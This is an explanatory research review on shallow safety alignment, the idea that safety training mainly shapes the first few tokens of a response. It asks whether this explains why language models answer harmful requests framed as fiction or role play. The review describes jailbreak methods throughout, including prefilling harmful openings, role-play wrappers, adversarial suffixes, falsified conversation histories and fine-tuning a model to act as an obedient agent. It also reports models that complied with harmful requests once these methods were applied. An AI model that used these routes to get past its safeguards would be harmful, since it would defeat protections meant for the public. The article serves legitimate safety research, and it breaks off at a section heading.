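# Shallow safety alignment as an explanation of why AI models comply with requests framed as fiction

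## Refusals, response openings and requests put as fiction

Large language models produce text by predicting it a small piece at a time. The companies that build chatbots on these models train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as instructions for making a weapon. But a model that refuses a plain request will sometimes answer the same request when it is part of a story, or when the prompt gives the model a character to speak as. Such prompts are a kind of jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to withhold.

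Shallow safety alignment is one proposed reason why AI models comply with harmful requests framed as fiction. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use the term for safety training that changes a model's output probabilities mainly in the first few words or so of a response. If they are right, asking for a story may work simply because stories do not open with a refusal. A rival explanation is that compliance depends mainly on the character the model is writing as. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of how these models generate text, how they learn to refuse, and what a user changes by asking for fiction.

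### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which is how *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) formally defines a language model. The software around the model picks one token, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

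The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. Write x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens, and π for the probabilities the model assigns. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t and y<sub><t</sub> stands for all the response tokens before it. Each factor depends on the prompt and on everything the response already contains. Two responses to the same prompt can part at the first token and never meet again, because every later factor is conditioned on that first difference. The formula is also indifferent to where the earlier tokens came from. A token that someone else typed into the response enters the calculation exactly as one the model chose.

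### Base models, aligned models and the teaching of refusal

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or something else that could plausibly come next on a web page. An aligned model is a base model that is trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat is the aligned version of Meta's base model Llama-2-7B.

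Developers usually start the further training with supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token objective as before, which raises the probability of each response token given the tokens before it (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). To teach refusal, developers include harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) starts from this practice to study how models represent refusal. Next comes preference training, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the other. For a harmful request, the chosen response is typically a refusal and the rejected one an answer. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses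 and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the supervised stage of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version used about 2.27 million prompts, of which roughly 90,000 (4%) concerned safety. That was enough to change the model's behaviour a great deal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the released checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. The reasoning version's rate was 8.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 7.6% at the end of training, while the ordinary instruction-following version's was 3.0% and then 3.9%. DPO raised the rate slightly in both versions, so nearly all of the reduction in this family came from supervised fine-tuning.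 The other 61% of the base model's responses were not necessarily refusals, since a base model may also ramble without giving a harmful answer.

Refusals learned this way tend to begin with the same few stock phrases, called refusal prefixes. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An aligned version of Google's Gemma began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

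### The chat template and the Assistant

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template produces that sequence by inserting control tokens that mark where each turn begins and whose turn it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, notes that chat models still work by continuing text, and gives the example of two models that were built from the same base model but use quite different control tokens. Most templates have user, assistant and system roles, with the system role used for standing instructions, which usually come at the start.

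Just before the model begins to write, the template normally adds the assistant header, the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message, although some models' templates don't need a header. Training always places the polite, helpful, refusing responses after the header. The Assistant is the character that emerges there, and the one a chat model presents by default.

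### Four things a user can change

Discussions of jailbreaks often fail to distinguish four changes to what the model reads. A harmless request makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about descaling a kettle.

| Change | What the user does | Where the added words sit | Who writes the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | Asks for a scene in which a woman tells her neighbour how she descales her kettle | User's turn | The model |
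| Role-play prompt | Tells the model to speak as a retired plumber, then asks how to descale a kettle | System message or user's turn | The model |
| Instruction about the opening | Asks the question plainly and adds that the answer must begin with the word "Vinegar" | User's turn | The model, if it obeys |
| Prefilling | Asks the question plainly and types "Vinegar" into the assistant's turn, after the header | Assistant's turn | The user |

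Fictional framing doesn't give the model a character to play. The Assistant can write the kettle scene as its author, as a novelist writes a murderer. A role-play prompt does give the model a character, and it needs no plot. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, a chatbot told to answer in the style of a pirate replies to a question about eating helicopters in pirate dialect, directly after an ordinary assistant header. The template still marks the turn as the assistant's, although the voice is a pirate's.

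The methods in the bottom two rows of the table can produce the same first word. A model can ignore an instruction to begin with "Vinegar" and refuse anyway. With prefilling, the word is already there when the model starts to write, so anything it does about the kettle must come afterwards. Experiments with prefilling can therefore show what a model does after a given opening, but not that a story would have led it to begin that way.

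Real prompts often combine these techniques. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) group role play and fictional framing in one family of jailbreaks with benign context framing, where the request poses as academic research or a controlled experiment. They note that attackers often combine the three. Harmless prompts can also combine role play with a prefilled opening. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once advised developers in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* to prefill a character's name so that Claude would stay in its role through a long conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now states that models from Claude 4.6 onward return an error if a developer prefills the final assistant turn, and it recommends plain instructions about how to begin instead. Tests of prefilling therefore depend largely on older models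 and on models whose weights anyone can download and run.

### The effect that needs explaining

A model may answer a request framed as fiction or role play that it would refuse if asked plainly. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured this effect in four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They placed each harmful request from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, inside four role-play wrappers. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the collection. Averaged over the wrappers, the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

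Some of that drop may have another cause. In all the models except Gemma, the plain requests came with a system message describing the model as a helpful assistant, and the wrapped requests did not. This confound is a problem here because the missing message is the one that names the Assistant. The wrappers also set the request in military intelligence work, academic threat analysis, a security exercise or a historical case study, and end with instructions about the task and the form of the answer, so they are not stories in the usual sense.

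In a second experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the system message fixed and added or removed parts of the wrapper. Adding the closing instructions about the answer to the invented scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points on average, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by a further 12.4. Much of the effect attributed to role play seems, at least in these prompts, to come from the scenario and the closing instructions.

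Indirect wording can also get requests past refusals without fiction. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Gemma-4-31B answered 1.9% of 647 requests when they were worded bluntly and 52.6% when the same requests were worded indirectly. Two independent graders both found harmful content in the answers to 86% of the 344 requests that were answered only when worded more softly. A story nearly always softens a request's wording too, so part of its effect may come from that softening rather than from plot or character.

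Such experiments usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under a given test condition. (Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests with an attack and call the same share without one the harmfulness rate.) The hard part is judging which answers count as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight common evaluators to identical responses from two models and obtained rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Even with a single judge, which scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough to count as success and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

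Fiction makes responses even harder to judge. The simplest evaluators check only for refusal phrases, so they count a story with no refusal as a successful attack even if it contains no usable information. Wan and colleagues describe a model that answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as parody. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that comparisons between models can also go wrong when the judge errs more often on one system's responses than on another's. A gap between two attack success rates is therefore most informative when both were measured with the same requests, judge and cutoff.

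### Two explanations, and a measure of difference

According to the shallow alignment explanation, models comply with requests framed as fiction because the framing leads them to begin with something other than a refusal. Safety training changed little beyond the opening of a response, so once the response has begun as a scene or a speech, the aligned model continues much as the base model would have.

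On the persona account, the model complies with requests framed as fiction because it is writing as a character other than the safety-trained Assistant. Safety training shaped the Assistant's behavior, but it was not applied to story characters such as a smuggler or a weapons engineer. The persona selection model is a more developed version of this idea.

Both could be true of the same model, and the open question is how much of the effect each accounts for. The shallow account does have the advantage of making a claim that researchers can check position by position, with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

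$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all possible outcomes v. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P assigns more probability to outcomes that are unlikely under Q.

Suppose the first token of a response either starts a refusal or does not. The aligned model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Swapping the two models gives about 1.36, so a study has to state which order it uses. Suppose the thirtieth token also has two possible outcomes, and the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 while the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence there is about 0.005, more than two hundred times smaller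 than at the first token.

Qi and colleagues compute the aligned model's divergence from the base model in this way at each position of a fixed harmful answer, giving both models the same prompt and the same earlier tokens. They call safety training shallow to the extent that the large divergences occur at the first few positions.

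## What it means for safety training to be a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues released their study of shallow safety alignment in June 2024 and presented it the next year at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They call safety alignment shallow when training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response, and deep when the model can still refuse after its response has started harmfully. They give no number for "few" and no threshold for "mainly", so shallowness is a matter of degree.

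### The extreme case

Take again the model whose developer has trained it to refuse questions about descaling a kettle. Suppose that one forbidden answer, h, begins with the token "Vinegar". The probability that the model gives this answer to the question x has two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The first factor is the probability of opening with "Vinegar", and the second is the probability of writing the rest of the answer once "Vinegar" is there. Qi and colleagues consider training that lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the answer looks impossible, but the model completes it every time if that one token gets into the response some other way.

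Real models almost never give a token a probability of exactly 0, but the same problem arises with less extreme probabilities. Suppose a harmful answer is 100 tokens long and two models each give it a total probability of about 0.001. In the shallow model, the opening token has probability 0.001 and every later token has probability 1. In the deep model, each of the 100 tokens has probability 0.933. A tester who asks the plain question and counts how often each model answers can't tell them apart. If the tester types in the first ten tokens, however, the shallow model always finishes the answer, while the deep model finishes it about twice in a thousand attempts (0.933<sup>90</sup> ≈ 0.002). Refusal rates on plain requests therefore don't measure depth, and researchers have to look at what a model does after a harmful answer has begun.

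### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Shallow alignment has a forerunner in the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 about alignment in general. Qi and colleagues summarise it as the claim that alignment changes only the format in which a model interacts with its users. That hypothesis concerns what training changes, whereas shallow alignment concerns where in the response the change occurs, so either could hold without the other. For example, a model trained to end every paragraph with a polite question would have changed only in format, but the change would appear throughout the response.

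Qi and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how training affects different parts of a text. Xiao Zhang and Ji Wu found that models adapt to a new topic or style mainly at the beginning of a text, and Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues found that aligned and base models differ less and less as a response gets longer. Lin's tests were not specifically about safety, so this kind of training may commonly concentrate some of its changes at the start. Qi's group added a study of the consequences for harmful requests.

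### Base models with the refusal begun for them

If safety training has to change only the opening of a response, a base model should behave much like an aligned one when its response begins with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this on HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. They placed a refusal prefix at the start of the base model's response and let the model continue. GPT-4 scored each result for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

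| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

With no opening supplied, the aligned version of Llama gave harmful answers to 0% of the instructions and the aligned version of Gemma to 2.1%. The longest refusal prefix brought the base models to about the same level. Nobody had trained these base models to refuse, so they presumably learned from ordinary text that people who say they can't do something rarely go on to do it. This fits the differences between prefixes. People often apologise and then help anyway, and an apology alone left about 14% of answers harmful in both base models. Adding "but I cannot" removed most of those.

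The experiment shows that a developer could get most of the measured safety just by making a few tokens likely. It doesn't show that real training works this way, though the aligned models' stock refusals suggest it might. But about 13 of Llama's 330 responses opened in some other way and the model still gave no harmful answers, so its safety didn't depend on those exact words.

### Where aligned and base models differ

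To test whether safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's responses, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each aligned model and its base model, token by token, on harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo they had jailbroken. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

Qi's group infer that an aligned model, once it is well into a harmful answer, continues much as the base model would. That is the most natural reading, but later tokens are also easier to predict, which could itself make the two models' predictions similar. Any competent model would give "vinegar" a high probability after "half a cup of white" in a passage about a kettle. When two models both give the same token a probability near 1, their predictions can't differ much, whatever their safety training.

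Small divergences can also add up. Suppose that at every token of a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.01% chance of breaking off to refuse and the aligned model has a 0.5% chance. The divergence at each position is about 0.015, compared with 1.15 for the first token in the earlier example, and would be almost invisible on a chart. Yet over 300 tokens, the aligned model would break off 78% of the time and the base model 3% of the time. So the divergence shows where training had its largest effect, but researchers have to run the model to learn whether it would finish a harmful answer.

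The measurements also cover only harmful answers to plain requests, not stories, in models with about 7 billion parameters. In a story, the harmful content may come hundreds of tokens after the opening. The aligned and base models might assign similar probabilities to the tokens that set the scene, then differ sharply where a character starts to explain something dangerous. Measurements on direct answers can't rule that out.

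### What a model does after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues ran the behavioural test on the same 330 pairs of requests and harmful answers. They prefilled the aligned model's response with the first few tokens of the harmful answer and let the model write the rest. Without prefilling, the attack success rate was close to zero. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it was 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

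The shape of this curve is good evidence that safety training is shallow. A five-token prefill had about three quarters of the effect of a 40-token one, and doubling the prefill from 20 to 40 tokens added less than a percentage point. If safety training had acted evenly along the response, longer prefills should have kept removing protection.

The levelling-off at 57% is harder to interpret. In the extreme case of shallow alignment, an aligned model behaves exactly like the base model after its first token. Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't get the top harmfulness score on 43% of the requests. Some of those responses may have been real recoveries, and others may have been weak or partial answers, which the base model produces too. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests with no prefilling, but a fair comparison would give it the same 40 tokens. Llama-2's safety training was at least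 largely shallow, though we can't tell from these figures whether it was entirely so.

Another limit, more important for fiction, is that the prefilled tokens came from real harmful answers, so they committed the model to answering as well as avoiding a refusal. A scene that opens with rain on a kitchen window also avoids a refusal, but it doesn't commit the model to writing anything harmful.

Qi and colleagues argue that shallowness also explains attacks in which the model writes the opening itself. In one, the attacker uses an automated search to find a string, called an adversarial suffix, and appends it to the request. The search is usually designed only to make an agreeable opening more likely, yet the suffix often produces a full harmful answer. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, it did so 36.5% of the time on HEx-PHI and 65.6% on AdvBench. In another attack, the attacker varies how the software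 picks tokens and draws many responses until one happens not to begin with a refusal. This succeeded on 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests.

These attacks are more like fictional framing than prefilling is, because the user controls only the request or the sampling. The suffix result suggests that if something in the prompt gets the model to begin by agreeing, the model tends to go on to comply. But a suffix found by search or a story could also affect the model in other ways.

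### Changing and protecting the opening

Developers often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and this can undo its safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps. The fine-tuning changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens of a response.

That observation alone doesn't show that the change at the opening caused the harm. The researchers also tried a training method that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and weakly discouraged changes to later tokens. After training this way on the same kind of harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence that refusals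 of plain requests depend on the opening. It doesn't show what the protected models would do if someone prefilled a harmful opening.

Another attack in this experiment is relevant to the persona account. The researchers trained the models to identify themselves as an absolutely obedient agent and to begin every answer by agreeing. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 79.5%, but only to 8.1% when the first tokens were protected. The shallow account readily predicts this, because a model that keeps its old opening should keep most of its safety even while it learns a new identity. But the attack taught the identity and the opening together, so protecting the opening may have kept the model from learning the identity properly.

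### Prefilling newer models

Llama-2 came out in 2023, and later models may not share its weaknesses. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested several newer families with much longer prefills. They took the prefills from harmful answers written by a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They prefilled the start of an answer, then searched the next 50 tokens of the tested model's response for refusal phrases.

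On AdvBench, the open models refused nearly all of the plain requests. After a 25-token prefill they refused fewer than 10%, and this was true even of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 needed a longer prefill before it stopped refusing most requests, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. With 500 prefilled tokens, an aligned version of Gemma 2 refused between 0% and 1.3%, depending on the set of requests.

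Zhang and colleagues counted a model as not refusing if it changed the subject or refused after the 50 tokens they searched, so a refusal rate below 10% doesn't mean an attack success rate above 90%. Inserting the assistant header again partway through often brought the refusal back, so the models could still recognise harm.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured harmful answers directly. The attack success rate averaged 49.6% across five models with prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, close to Qi's figures for Llama-2. Additional training aimed at jailbreak prompts lowered the average to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B's rate stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%.

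*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the largest test of prefilling so far. It covered 50 open-weight models, 23 kinds of prefilled text and 179 requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers tried five versions of each kind of text and counted a success if any of the five got a seriously harmful answer, according to two automated judges. This gives higher success rates than a single attempt would.

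Of 23 kinds of text, the one that worked best on each model succeeded on more than 90% of requests for four of six recent large models, and on 74% for GLM-4.7. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more robust, but at least one of the 23 kinds still worked on 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

These rates are harder to interpret for models that reason before they answer. Struppek and colleagues usually put the prefilled text at the start of the reasoning. Several models then wrote out harmful instructions in their reasoning but refused in the final answer, and the researchers counted these cases as successful attacks. That is reasonable, since an attacker can read the reasoning, but the models did recover by the final answer. The larger gpt-oss model mostly resisted text placed in its reasoning, giving harmful answers to 25% of requests when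 every kind of prefilled text was available. The rate was at least 99% when the text was placed in the final answer instead.

The study's most informative comparison for the shallow account is between different openings that all avoid a refusal. A generic expression of agreement succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, averaged over the six recent models. An agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the most effective kind of text on 73.7%. If avoiding a refusal were all that mattered, these openings should have worked about equally well.

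Safety training in these newer models therefore seems to reach at least a little past a short agreement. A defender of the shallow account can reply that five or six bland tokens leave the model free to add "but I can't help with that", and that the crucial opening is a bit longer than it was for Llama-2. That is plausible, but it makes the account less simple, because the content of the opening now matters. For a story, this means considering what the first sentences commit the model to.

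### Models that notice the prefilled text

Another weakness of prefilling as a test is that a model may detect that it didn't write the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. Harmful questions would have made the results ambiguous, because a model might reject a prefill for its content without detecting that the text wasn't its own. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions that it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's turn.

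When the inserted text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the choice the reasoning supported in 48.6% of cases. When asked afterwards whether someone had inserted part of its earlier output, it never mistook its own text for an insertion. It recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions that went against its preferences, depending on where they had been placed. Recognising an insertion was largely separate from resisting it. When the insertion was the beginning of the answer, the most direct parallel to Qi's experiment, Opus 4.5 recognised it but still went along with it in 28% of cases.

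These results suggest that some recent models don't simply continue whatever opening they are given, even when no refusal is at stake. In all eight models Wang and colleagues analysed, resistance was much more common when the inserted text contradicted the model's usual preference than when it agreed with it. A model might return to its usual answer because a stable preference keeps acting throughout the response, or because it detects a mismatch in the text. Either way, a low success rate for prefilling doesn't necessarily show that a recent model's safety training is deep, and the same model might behave differently after an opening it wrote itself.

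### Who can still run the test

Since Anthropic's newer models reject prefilled text, outside researchers can't repeat Qi's experiment on them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give 15 June 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4, the Claude model that Zhang's group tested. Anthropic seems to have ended prefilling partly for safety. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls the prefilling of incomplete responses "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Anthropic kept the ability to prefill for its own automated audits.

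Several Chinese companies still offer prefilling, which lets developers supply the start of a model's response. Kimi offers it as *Partial Mode* and recommends it for keeping a character consistent in role play. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a beta setting for it, and Alibaba Cloud shows how to do it with a Qwen coding model. Prefilling can also still be tested on open-weight models.

Role-play makes it harder to choose between the two accounts. Starting a response with a character's name gives it an opening that isn't a refusal, but also identifies the speaker to the model. If the model then complies, both accounts can explain why.

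Removing the feature doesn't prevent every related attack. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 is still vulnerable, though less than other models, to a falsified conversation in which the Assistant has already cooperated with misuse in earlier turns. In this attack, the model writes its entire next response, including the opening. The false history might work by making the model less likely to begin with a refusal, which would fit the shallow alignment explanation, or equally by presenting the Assistant as a character who helps with such things.

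## Why the effect of safety training gathers at the start of a response

Developers train models on whole refusals. Qi and colleagues quote a typical refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat that is 325 tokens long. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training on so much text mainly changes the opening of a response, some involving what the training examples leave out and others involving how a model learns from them.

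### What the training examples leave out

Qi and colleagues briefly suggest an explanation of their own but don't test it. People write the responses for supervised fine-tuning, and someone who wants to refuse a harmful request does so from the first word. Hardly anyone would write half a page of harmful instructions and then refuse, so the model gets few if any examples of refusing partway through a response.

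Reinforcement learning does little to fill this gap, because it scores only what the model writes. Once the model opens nearly every response with a refusal, training almost never penalises it for what it would have written after a harmful opening. If the kettle model begins with "Vinegar" once in 1,000 responses, a developer who samples 10,000 responses will see what follows that word only about ten times.

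Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns a similar idea into a theorem about the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that a training step makes to the model's weights. Let h<sub>t</sub> be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens, and let θ stand for the weights. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

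Each position contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there affects how harmful the response is likely to be. If the first k tokens determine how harmful the response will be, later positions contribute nothing. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon, and concludes that more data or better optimisation wouldn't make training affect positions beyond it. To do that, developers would have to change what the training rewards.

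The formula also accounts for Qi's point about rare openings, because it averages over the responses the model writes. Suppose the tenth token determines whether an answer that opens with "Vinegar" is harmful. If training cuts the share of responses with that opening from a half to one in 1,000, the tenth token's contribution becomes 500 times smaller, even though that token still determines whether those answers are harmful.

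The theorem applies to real models to the extent that the opening of a response determines whether the whole response is harmful. The opening probably doesn't determine this completely, since Llama-2-7B-Chat often failed to give a fully harmful answer even after a 40-token prefill. Young also points out that harm depends on meaning, so an opening could make a harmful answer certain without fixing its wording. Because a model uses the same weights at every position, training aimed at the opening also shifts later predictions. Young proves that shifts beyond the harm horizon are uncorrelated with harm, so a difference from the base model late in a response isn't by itself a sign of deep alignment.

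The harm horizon also varies with the prompt. The first sentence of a story rarely determines whether the story will contain usable instructions, so the horizon should come much later in a story than in a reply to a plain request. If developers trained a model on many such stories and penalised the harmful ones, Young's formula implies that the training would affect later tokens too. The model could then be shallowly aligned on plain requests but more deeply aligned on stories like those in its training.

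Preference data may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals* (by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, a different group from the one that named shallow alignment) found that the difference between a preferred response and a rejected one often lies in the early tokens. Training on such pairs gives a model little signal to change the later tokens.

### When later tokens are already predictable

DPO does show the model harmful answers, as the rejected responses, so missing examples can't be the whole explanation. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a cause that applies to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They call it autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that predicts one token at a time to continue the kind of response already begun. After "I cannot", for example, the base model already gives the rest of a refusal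 high probability, so safety training has little left to change in those later tokens.

Their formal assumption is that for any small number ε, there is a position t<sub>c</sub> after which the base model gives each next token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε:

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

They assume that both refusals and harmful answers become almost completely predictable once they are under way.

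Near-certainty matters because of how a model produces probabilities. It first computes a number for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token in the training response. The derivative of this loss with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − p), so training pushes the logit up with a strength of 1 − p. The table shows this push for three probabilities, and how each probability changes if the logit rises by 1 while the other logits stay fixed.

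| Probability of the training token | Push on its logit | Probability after the logit rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.996 |

If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.20 as the first token and "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your", training pushes up the logit of "I" 80 times as strongly as that of "request". All positions share the same weights, so the large push at the opening could in principle disturb every later prediction, but a near-certain prediction hardly moves when its logit changes.

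In DPO, training pushes down the tokens of harmful answers, but the strength of the push is again proportional to 1 − p. So the more probable the next harmful token is under the base model, the less DPO initially pushes it down.

Lyu and colleagues prove that under their assumption, after a fixed number of training steps,

$$\lVert \pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) - \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

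where δ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The aligned model's later predictions therefore stay close to the base model's. The proof requires bounds on how sharply the model's outputs respond to its weights, and a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows. This limits how far the weights can move in total, so the theorem covers only fairly light training. The researchers take it as given that training succeeds at the opening.

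The bigger difficulty is that the theorem assumes next-token probabilities near 1. The researchers measured these probabilities in the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, as they expected, but then levelled off at around 0.5. In the table, going from 0.20 to 0.50 weakens the push only from 0.80 to 0.50. The proof relies on a bound of √(2ε) on how strongly the probabilities respond to the logits. The bound is about 0.14 when ε is 0.01, but it rises to 1 when ε is 0.5. The response can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the probabilities they measured.

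Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call their measurements evidence for a softer version of the assumption. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would work equally well. This is a fair point and suggests a way to repair the argument. If the base model splits its probability between "your request" and "this request", training on either one produces a sizeable gradient but mostly teaches the model which wording to use. Later tokens might then produce large gradients that have little to do with safety. Nobody has yet proved this version of the argument.

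Qi and colleagues found more direct evidence when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples. The loss and the size of the gradient were both much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. We would expect this from Lyu's argument, since an aligned model assigns a low probability to a harmful opening but can predict much of what follows. However, the experiment measured training that removes safety, and the gradients might be distributed differently when a developer trains a base model to refuse.

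### Incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, agree that later tokens receive too weak a training signal, but give different reasons. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive gradients from many parts of the loss. Safety training therefore ends before the model has fully learned safe behavior at later positions.

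This is less convincing than Lyu's argument as a general claim about how these models learn. Pretraining uses the same kind of next-token loss, and base models learn to predict the later parts of documents well. These models are also transformers, which have no separate set of weights for early positions. Lyu's argument avoids both problems because it attributes a weak training signal only to places where the model already predicts the training text.

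Bach and colleagues' evidence comes from the outputs of finished models. They counted base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. For harmful requests with openings designed to get past a refusal, they found about 45 such tokens at each of the first positions and 35 at later ones. For ordinary instructions, the counts were 30 and 25. They interpret the base-favoured tokens at later positions as a sign of incomplete learning.

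Probabilities have to add up to 1, so if the base and aligned models differ at all, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the aligned model does. The most common of these tokens were line breaks, brackets and the token that ends a text, which doesn't suggest a hidden preference for harm. The comparison also paired the base model of Llama 3.1 with the aligned model of Llama 3, so some differences may come from the change of release.

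Their intervention is more informative. They lowered the probabilities of tokens that were likely under the base model while an aligned Llama 3.1 model was writing, which exaggerates the differences between the two models. When the response was prefilled with four harmful tokens, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by only a point or two. If the two models had been identical after those four tokens, there would have been no differences to exaggerate. So safety training seems to have some useful effect beyond the opening, though perhaps not far beyond it. A low attack success rate doesn't show that the model refused, since garbled text would also count as harmless.

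### Token counts and branches

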